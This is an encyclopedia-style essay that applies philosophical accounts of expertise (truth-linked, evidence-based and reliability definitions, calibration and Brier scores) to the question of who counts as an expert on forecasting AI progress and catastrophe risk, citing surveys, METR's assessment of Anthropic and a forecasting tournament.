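# Philosophical accounts of expertise and the future of AI

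## What it means to call someone an expert on AI's future

An expert is, roughly, someone much more competent in a subject than most people. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists disagree about what that competence consists of. Their disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments, companies and journalists regularly ask experts how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it will become, and it is not obvious whom they should ask.

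Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), wrote that there is "no obvious job or credential" that makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose staff had written many of the technical reports he relied on. He listed the questions those reports analysed and the fields each question draws on. Comparing AI models with human brains requires neuroscience as well as AI, and comparing them with animals requires ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Estimating the cost of training a very large system means fitting curves to the costs of past systems. Making a forecast only from basic facts, such as how many years and researchers have gone into AI so far, requires philosophy and probability theory.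 Whether the world economy could start growing by more than 30% a year is a question for growth economics and economic history, and the record of past AI hype is a subject for historians. Nobody trains in all of these fields together, and when Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews, it went to machine-learning researchers for one report and economists for another.

Karnofsky thought AI researchers had only part of the picture, and compared relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. They similarly describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

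Karnofsky also doubted that forecasting transformative AI is suited to being an academic field. He compared it to the election model at FiveThirtyEight, a site that gave odds on who would win, whereas political scientists study how governments and voters interact. He also compared it to financial trading, where people try to predict prices rather than explain recessions as economists do, and to the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he had worked. GiveWell's staff ask which charity does the most good per dollar and leave the causes of poverty to development economists. These comparisons are suggestive but not conclusive, since Karnofsky himself noted that climate science is an academic field even though its researchers put a great deal of work into forecasting.

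A sceptic might want to wait until hundreds or thousands of specialists had criticised each other's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. Karnofsky replied that there might not be time to wait, and that critics were more likely to find the flaws in a claim once people took it seriously. His argument is about how to act without a body of experts.

Some of what was missing in 2021 now exists, including people whom others call experts on forecasting AI. In a pilot survey on the automation of AI research, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, questioned eight "AI forecasting domain experts" and ten superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters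 for predictions every month. Whether it is right to call any of these people experts on forecasting AI depends on what "expert" means.

### Being an expert and being taken for one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann separates the question of what an expert is from the question of how laypeople can identify one. He points out that a scientific genius is an expert even if nobody has noticed, while a successful charlatan is regarded as an expert but lacks the competence. A further question about AI's future is whether anyone has the expertise at all.

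A subject can have specialists but no experts. Grundmann's example is the phrenologist Franz Gall, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert on personality, because skull shape does not reveal it. Ptolemy, by contrast, was an expert astronomer for his time, although he believed that the sun went round the earth. Someone who has read everything about the arrival of transformative AI and thought about it for years could turn out to be an expert, like Ptolemy, or only a specialist, like Gall.

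80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), by Benjamin Todd, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Todd wrote that no experts can say when AGI will arrive, and that there are only groups with different weaknesses. Company leaders see the next generation of models first, but they have reason to hype their work. Published AI researchers understand the technology but may not be good at judging broad trends across their field. Superforecasters have a record of predicting near-term events, but that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. The dates by which these groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving ranged from 2026 (company leaders) to about 2047 (superforecasters questioned in 2022). The groups answered at different times and used different definitions, so only part of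 that range reflects disagreement. Todd still gave some weight to every group, which is consistent with his claim that there are no experts, because many people can know something useful about a question without being full experts on it.

Different organisers apply the label "expert" to different people, so the label alone does not settle who is an expert on AI's future. Grace and colleagues chose respondents who had published in any of six leading AI venues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others, 2026) had an Expert Advisory Panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member. A publication or a nomination is some evidence of competence, but it is weaker evidence of competence at answering a particular question, such as how likely a catastrophe is this century.

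The subject here is what expertise is and whether anyone has it about AI's future. These questions come before the problem of how an outsider should choose between apparent experts who contradict each other, which has its own literature. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that in the hard cases, applying the usual criteria, such as track record or agreement with other specialists, takes real expertise.

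### Domains and definitions

Every claim to expertise covers some set of questions or tasks, which philosophers call its domain. Grundmann notes that a domain may be a whole discipline or one highly specific task, and that nobody is an expert on everything. In their reference entry *Experts*, Eder and Brössel add that expertise is also relative to a time, since people can gain and later lose the relevant abilities.

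"AI" is too broad a domain to be useful in describing someone's expertise. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, Severin Field found that many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may cause worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. Either way, a person can be skilled at building models without being familiar with the case for danger, and vice versa.

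Even a domain that sounds narrow can contain two questions. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the task milestone by 2047 and of the occupation milestone by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The wording may have swayed respondents, or they may have seen a difference between tasks and occupations that the definitions leave out. Anyone who claims expertise on "when AI will overtake people" therefore has to say which question they mean.

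The term "transformative AI" also needs careful definition. Luke Muehlhauser's short note *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser complained that most readers took this to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected that the comparison still leaves it unclear what an advance in AI would have to do to count. They are right that it gives no sharp test. In what follows,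 "transformative AI" means AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more, though this definition has the same vague boundary.

### Four test questions

An account of expertise is easier to judge against particular cases. Four questions about AI's future will serve as test cases throughout:

1. The benchmark question: what will the best public model score on a named benchmark, a standard set of test problems, in twelve months?
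2. The researcher question: in what year will AI outperform the best human AI researchers?
3. The catastrophe question: what is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100?
4. The safety-method question: will a given safety method still work on systems more capable than people?

| | Time range | Feedback | Fields involved | Does the thing asked about exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | One year | A score, on a known date | Mainly machine learning | The benchmark does; the winning model may not yet |
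| Researcher question | Unknown, perhaps years or decades | Partial signs on the way, then one event | Machine learning, economics, the study of how research gets done | Only in part: AI does some research work |
| Catastrophe question | Up to 2100 | Almost none on the question itself | Machine learning, security, politics, economics and others | No |
| Safety-method question | Depends on when such systems arrive | Tests on today's models | Machine learning, and whatever bears on how more capable systems would behave | The method does; the systems do not |

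People who forecast benchmark scores find out quickly whether they were right, and the results are sometimes embarrassing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey of its panel in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that this was five problems out of fifteen, so the leap was less dramatic than the percentages make it look. Still, everyone on the panel could see that a model had already reached the median forecast for 2030.

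Feedback on the researcher question is harder to interpret. METR reported in 2025 that people were making some progress in measuring how well AI does AI research, but disagreed considerably about what the measurements implied, with some doubting that automating the research would speed up progress enough to transform the economy. A forecaster can follow these measurements for years without learning whether the date they predicted is right.

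The same survey can ask experts some questions that can be checked soon and others that can't. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted how long a software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Panelists also gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answer was 80%, and nothing that happened during the weeks of the survey could show whether that was a good answer. The AGI question is also odd because the panel's own later opinion would settle it, whereas the software question can be settled by running a test.

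Forecasts of catastrophe, meaning an outcome on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control, are especially hard to check. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that won't show that a forecaster who said 10% was wrong. Nearer events offer some indirect evidence of forecasters' accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-range questions from a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, all of which had resolved by mid-2025.

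The safety-method question is hard to answer less because it is about the future than because the systems it concerns don't exist yet. Jan Leike, who works on making AI systems behave as intended at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that such work was still "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman and people could still read and understand their outputs. AI already exceeds people at particular tasks, but the question is about systems that exceed people generally, including the people who check the systems' work. Researchers can get part of the way by testing on larger models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a method for reducing deception, which AI agents had developed, stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. This is better evidence than a test on one model alone, but the larger model is still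 one that people can check.

### Kinds of expertise and accounts of it

Philosophers usually distinguish cognitive from practical expertise. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce describes cognitive expertise as a matter of knowledge and understanding, and practical expertise as competence at performing a task, such as playing the piano or football. Bruce Weinstein, in *What is an expert?*, treats the two as logically distinct. He defines cognitive expertise as the capacity to give strong justifications for claims in a domain, and practical expertise as the capacity to perform a skill well by the standards of a practice. Eder and Brössel see no strict line between the two kinds.

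The distinction matters for AI because the best-known specialists are often people who build it. An engineer who can train a frontier model has rare practical expertise. But answering any of the four test questions means making a judgement, and skill at training models does not guarantee good judgement about where they will be in ten years. Forecasting is harder to classify, since it produces judgements but is also a skill that people improve with practice. Grundmann leaves open whether cognitive expertise is a special case of practical expertise.

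No definition of expertise has won wide acceptance, as Eder and Brössel note. Levy offers one that he intends to be neutral: experts have far greater capacities or far more evidence than other people in some domain, and are significantly more reliable at answering questions in it as a result. Jamie Watson, in *Expertise*, draws a broader line between "objective" accounts, which leave out what other people think of the expert, and accounts on which other people's opinion matters. The main families are these:

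- Truth-linked accounts, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, define an expert by how many truths and how few falsehoods the person believes in the domain.
- Evidence-linked accounts look instead to how much evidence the person has and how well they reason from it.
- Reliability accounts ask whether the person's method tends to give true answers, or accurate probabilities, over a range of questions.
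- Skill accounts, common among psychologists, treat expertise as superior performance that people acquire through practice.
- Novice-oriented accounts define experts by their ability to help laypeople answer questions or carry out tasks that they could not manage alone.
- Research-oriented accounts, of which Croce's is one, define experts by their ability to advance their discipline.
- Reputational accounts hold that a person is an expert only if others recognise them as one.
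- Immersion accounts, which come from the sociology of science, hold that people become experts by taking part in the life of a specialist community and absorbing what its members know without being able to spell it out.

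## Expertise as having more truths, or better evidence, than most people

People usually consult experts because they want true answers. Alvin Goldman built his truth-linked account of expertise on this. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he proposed that experts have more true beliefs "and/or" fewer false beliefs in their domain than the vast majority of people. He added that they must also be able to use what they know to answer new questions. By 2018 he had changed "and/or" to "and", and had set several definitions side by side:

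- Comparative: someone is an expert about a domain if and only if they have more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than most people.
- Comparative with a threshold: the person meets the comparative condition, and the absolute number of their true beliefs about the domain is also very substantial.
- Evidence only: the person has substantially more evidence about the domain, or better evidence, or both, than most people in the group used for comparison.
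- Evidence and reasoning: the person has more or better evidence than most of that group, and also regularly adjusts their degrees of belief to fit all of their evidence.

Goldman preferred the definitions based on truth, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes evidence good, so a belief could be justified by one standard but not another. He did not think any single definition fits every use of the word. He considered dropping the comparison with other people, which would make most native speakers of English experts on English.

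Goldman wanted a threshold because of cases like this one. An astronomer discovers a planet in a distant galaxy that almost nobody else knows exists, and so far she has only three beliefs about it, all true. She knows more about the planet than nearly everyone, but Goldman doubted that three true beliefs make her an expert on it. The case also reveals a flaw in the comparative definition. Read strictly, it requires an expert to have fewer false beliefs than most people, but people who have never heard of the planet have no false beliefs about it. The astronomer therefore cannot qualify, however much she learns.

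Goldman's other test case, the best physician of the eighth century, raises the question of whom to compare an expert with. This physician had far more false medical beliefs than an average doctor has today, yet he was plausibly an expert for his period. Goldman answers that speakers choose a comparison group to suit the conversation, and in this case they might choose other eighth-century physicians. The physician would then compare well with his group, but he may still fall short of the threshold, because the absolute number of truths it requires does not change with the period.

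Ferreira Filho's *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach* recounts a similar objection from Jamie Watson, who argues that if current physics is correct, Newton's physics was false, so a definition that ties expertise to truth cannot make Newton an expert even in his own time. Physicists two centuries from now may say the same of today's physicists. Watson's objection seems too strong, since Newton had many true beliefs about where the planets would appear, even if the theory behind them was wrong. Whether he qualifies as an expert depends on which beliefs count and how much weight each one gets. Goldman agreed that the important truths should count most, but knew no easy way to say which those are. This gap matters for AI, because someone who had memorised every model's score on every benchmark would have thousands of true beliefs about AI, but might have no idea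 what the scores imply.

### How many false beliefs an expert may have

The philosophers Oliver Scholz and David Coady criticized the requirement that experts have few false beliefs, since anyone can meet it by having no beliefs at all. Croce, who sets out their objections, imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything about conventional medical experiments. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment, whereas the oncologists testing it probably have some. If having fewer false beliefs is enough for expertise, as "and/or" allows, then the herbalist is an expert on the treatment. If it is necessary, as "and" implies, then the oncologists may not be experts. Researchers who propose bold new theories face the same problem, because they risk being wrong about things on which laypeople have no opinion.

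AI forecasters regularly risk holding false beliefs. A forecaster who publishes dates for when AI will outperform human researchers, and for the milestones before that, will almost certainly get many of them wrong, whereas someone who refuses to give a date has no false beliefs about it.

Croce would drop the requirement and count only true beliefs. Ferreira Filho points out that this would favour gullible people, who believe whatever they hear and so pick up many truths along with the falsehoods. Goldman himself weakened the requirement in a footnote, suggesting that experts might need only a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs. This would exclude the gullible person and tolerate some of the bold researcher's mistakes, but it favours people who have few opinions. A newspaper reader with 20 true beliefs about AI and one false one has a better ratio than a researcher with 900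 true beliefs and 100 false ones. A ratio therefore works only alongside a minimum number of true beliefs, and Coady denies that experts need to meet any minimum.

### Whether there is a minimum

Goldman argued in 2001 that expertise has a minimum standard, using the example of Jones, whose neighbours hold many false beliefs about some subject. Jones has avoided a few of these errors, but Goldman thought this did not make him an expert. Coady replied that people who are significantly better informed than most of their community are experts, "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view".

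Croce illustrates the dispute with the example of Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer. She reads an introductory medical textbook, watches the healer's treatments carefully and begins to challenge him. Coady would call her an expert in medicine within her community, but Goldman would not. Croce sides with Coady, but only on the assumption that the function of experts is to help laypeople, an assumption Croce later rejects.

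Which of these accounts is right matters a great deal for AI forecasting. Most people have probably never considered how much of AI research a machine could do. Someone who has read two or three good reports on it therefore has more true beliefs about it than most people, and could be an expert in Coady's sense while knowing very little. Grundmann treats it as a platitude that experts are significantly better than average, but that standard is still easy to meet when the average person knows almost nothing about the subject.

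If experts must meet a threshold, on the other hand, there may be no experts on a subject. This could explain how METR could recruit "AI forecasting domain experts" in 2025 while Benjamin Todd was writing that no experts can say when AGI will arrive. METR's recruits surely knew more about the subject than most people, but Todd was asking whether anyone knows enough to give the answer. His standard is more useful for people who intend to rely on a forecast. Similarly, Emma's neighbours would do better to ask her than the faith healer, but she doesn't know enough for them to let her operate.

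### True beliefs about the future

Truth-linked definitions apply to forecasts only if forecasts can be true or false. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle asked whether it is already true or false that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Many hold that it is, although nobody can yet tell which. On that view, if AI first outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2031, people who expect this today already have a true belief. Some of today's forecasters could then be experts on this question, although nobody, including the forecasters themselves, could yet know it.

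Others hold that the future is open, and that a statement about it is neither true nor false while its outcome is still undetermined. In that case, nobody yet has true beliefs about the year AI will overtake researchers, and nobody can be an expert on it by either truth-linked definition. A defender of Goldman could reply that a forecaster's expertise consists of true beliefs about the present, such as how fast costs are falling. This is sensible, but it changes the domain, because people can know present trends very well and still disagree about where they lead. Another reply is to call forecasters experts only in retrospect, once events have made their forecasts true or false.

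The catastrophe question is hard to fit to either view because it asks for a probability. A catastrophe will either happen by 2100 or not, so no outcome will correspond to an answer of 10%. Goldman allowed for this by accepting high degrees of belief in place of beliefs. The natural restatement is that experts give higher probabilities to true answers than most people do. Someone's score on *n* questions is the average probability they give to the true answers, (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*, where *p*₁ is the probability they give to the true answer to the first question, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. An expert scores well above most people.

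Scoring people by the average probability they give to the truth rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. A person who gives it probability *q* has an expected score of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. So people who treat everything more likely than not as certain will tend to outscore people whose probabilities are exactly right. Scoring by squared error, as forecasting tournaments commonly do, removes this problem.

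No scoring rule can remove luck from a single question. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 20%. If there is no catastrophe, the first gave the actual outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the first scores better. Someone who said 0% would score better than either, even if the world had come very close to catastrophe. This kind of luck would mostly average out over hundreds of unrelated questions, but the catastrophe question will be settled only once.

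### Whether the definition can guide anyone now

An obvious objection to defining expertise in terms of truth is that it may take decades, or even centuries, to find out who was an expert. Goldman accepted this, but replied that facts are often hard to discover and still exist. This reply successfully defends the definition, because someone can be an expert without anyone noticing, but it is little help to a minister who has to decide this year whose forecast to believe.

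A definition of this kind can still guide people if something they can observe now tends to accompany true beliefs. In medicine, enough past diagnoses have proved right or wrong to show which kinds of training and experience go with being right. Nobody has a comparable set of settled cases for the researcher question or the catastrophe question. Goldman's definition therefore describes what to look for in a forecaster, but people can't yet use it to pick one out.

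Some beliefs that bear on AI's future get tested quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the pace of AI progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In November METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On a truth-linked definition, a forecast that was too low counts against the forecaster, even if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Mowshowitz thinks that people who were very surprised by METR's estimate had misjudged the evidence they already had. This criticism belongs instead with the evidence-linked definitions.

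### Unequal evidence about AI research at Anthropic

Nobody has to wait decades to apply an evidence-linked definition of expertise, because it depends on what evidence people have already seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an unusually clear case. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. The data included training measurements, internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts of a future model's performance.

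METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI was helping to improve AI.

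METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) describes what was left. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She could see the acceleration on one internal index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, but not a wide range of other evidence for it or METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause.

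By Goldman's evidence-only definition, METR's assessors are experts on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Cotra is too, compared with most people. But she and every other outsider have less evidence than the assessors, and this can mislead them however well they reason. METR also saw a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

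Outsiders have some evidence about what insiders know. Mowshowitz argues that, before METR's assessment, people at the AI companies were saying loudly that their private information pointed to rapid progress, and that others should have taken this into account. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic, for example, was about to sell shares to the public. METR's assessment is better evidence than the companies' own statements because METR accepts no payment for such work and had the right to disclose that material had been redacted.

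Outsiders can also reason well from the evidence they have. Cotra started from METR's estimate that progress had doubled and worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute is not growing any faster, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate. Cotra allowed for two to three times, given the uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.
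2. Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally, in a simple model where progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra compute, labour must then rise by the square of the improvement, which gives four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This brought her estimate to perhaps ten times.

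Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's calculation is encouraging, but she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and self-reports are weak evidence. Her calculation still shows why Goldman's fuller definition includes reasoning as well as evidence. Coady's proposal, that experts are simply people who are much better informed, leaves out reasoning. Ferreira Filho objects that someone could have an enormous amount of information and draw false conclusions from all of it.

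A requirement that experts also reason well is hard to apply here, because outsiders cannot check how well METR reasoned from evidence they are not allowed to see. Access to the evidence did not settle everything either. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and members of its team disagreed.

It is also uncertain how far the assessors' advantage extends. Someone can have plenty of evidence that has no bearing on the question, as Franz Gall did with his skulls. METR's data are certainly relevant to Anthropic's recent progress. How relevant they are to when AI will outperform the best human researchers depends partly on whether improvement on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, carries over to the messier parts of research. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. If it is, the assessors have much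 better evidence than other people about the past year at Anthropic, but only slightly better evidence about when AI will outperform the best researchers.

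## Reliability, and why it cannot yet be checked for long-range AI forecasts

People can have excellent evidence and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Reliability accounts of expertise therefore look at how well a person's methods work. They build on process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Goldman published in 1979, long before he defined expertise. On this theory, a belief is justified if the mental process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. That share need not be 100%, but it must be well over half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning count as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not.

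On this view, experts use methods that are far more reliable within their domain than most people's. This deals with luck better than the truth-linked definitions do. Someone who draws 2031 out of a hat as the year when AI will outperform the best human researchers may turn out to be right, but the method is still unreliable. Likewise, a forecaster who uses reliable methods is still a good forecaster after one bad miss.

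Reliability can mean how often a process has given true answers, or how often it would give them across a range of possible circumstances. Because AI will have only one history, the second sense matters more for judging a long-range forecaster, but people can check forecasts only against what actually happened.

A method can also be reliable without anyone knowing it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence for or against having it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought this belief unjustified, and some reliabilists now require supporting evidence as well as a reliable process. Someone may already have a reliable way of predicting AI decades ahead, but like Norman they would have no evidence that it is reliable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario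 Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Counting true beliefs doesn't work for probabilities, so reliability accounts need another measure. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Weather forecasters are perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days they give an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance, and so on.

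Another measure is the Brier score. For a single question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still have different Brier scores. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town, and Ana gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Ben says 90% on half of the mornings, and it rains on nine-tenths of those days. On the other mornings he says 10%, and it rains on one-tenth of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ana's Brier score is 0.25, while Ben's is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. Ben scores better because he can usually tell wet days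 from dry ones. Goldman similarly objected that a person who is right 70% of the time could achieve perfect calibration by being 70% confident of everything, with no good reason for that confidence in many cases.

The Brier score doesn't reward overconfidence, because it squares the errors. On an event with a 60% chance of happening, someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, and someone who says 100% can expect 0.40. No forecaster can expect to do better than 0.24 on such a question, yet that is barely better than the 0.25 Ana gets for saying 50% every day. The philosophers Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang therefore object to using the Brier score as a measure of reliability, because it counts against anyone whose evidence only supports middling probabilities. So the score can fairly compare forecasters only on the same questions. A person who forecasts AI breakthroughs will usually have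 a worse score than one who forecasts whether it will rain in the Sahara, but may still be the better forecaster.

### The generality problem

Reliability is a property of kinds of process, and the process behind any particular forecast belongs to many kinds. The problem of saying which kind matters is called the generality problem. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, but also, more narrowly, vision, and the visual experience of a maple tree in sunshine. Each of these may have a different success rate, and it is unclear which one determines whether his belief is justified.

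Suppose a superforecaster extends the trend in benchmark scores and concludes that AI will probably outperform the best human researchers by 2040. This forecast can be classed by who made it (a superforecaster), its subject (AI), its method (extrapolation), or the kind of event it predicts (an unprecedented one more than ten years away). Superforecasters have an excellent record on short-range questions, but there is almost no record for forecasts of unprecedented events that far ahead.

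The choice matters because accuracy seems to vary with the kind of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas. AI may be another exception. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Some of the specialists he draws on doubt that this pattern needs explaining.

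Even "forecasts about AI" may be too broad a category for judging a forecaster's reliability. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. This record gives good grounds for trusting Kokotajlo on the benchmark question, but weaker grounds for trusting him on the catastrophe question, which depends heavily on politics.

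Philosophers have proposed several ways of choosing the right kind of process. Erik Olsson would use ordinary people's descriptions, since people tend to settle on the same intermediate level of detail. But they would probably describe the process behind any forecast as "forecasting", which puts predictions about tomorrow's weather in the same class as predictions about the year 2100. James Beebe's proposal, which looks more promising, is to start with everyone who uses the same procedure for handling information and then narrow the class until dividing it further makes no statistical difference to accuracy. If extrapolating a trend is less accurate over thirty years than over one, the thirty-year extrapolations form a separate class. Checking whether it is less accurate would require enough resolved thirty-year forecasts, which the field lacks.

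Goldman thinks people can often judge reliability without solving the problem. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and reasonably concludes that her technique is reliable, though he couldn't describe it in detail. This is a fair reply when there are many similar cases to observe, so it helps much more with the benchmark question than with the catastrophe question.

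Reliability also changes over time. Matthew Frise gives the example of weather forecasts, which are better than they were twenty years ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that many of his AI predictions from early 2025 were too slow because he had placed them halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also failed to see that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score might take as long to go from 2% to 4% as it later takes to go from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts have been more accurate since. If he is right, his whole record makes him look less reliable than he now is, but the forecasts he has made since correcting his mistakes go back less than a year.

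### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct attempt to connect short-range accuracy with long-range judgement began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also tried to change each other's minds, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

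The groups differed most over AI, where the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.38%, and least over nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so a general outlook may have influenced their answers as much as knowledge of each subject. Months of argument changed few minds. However, several participants later complained about the format, in which they wrote notes to large teams of mostly anonymous strangers and waited days for a reply. Their failure to agree may therefore be weak evidence of whether better conversations could have brought them together.

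The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, many of whose members are worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The wording of the question may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in…") than in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Members of the public clearly had no reliable method for estimating such small risks, which are also impossible to measure directly.

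By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
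| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

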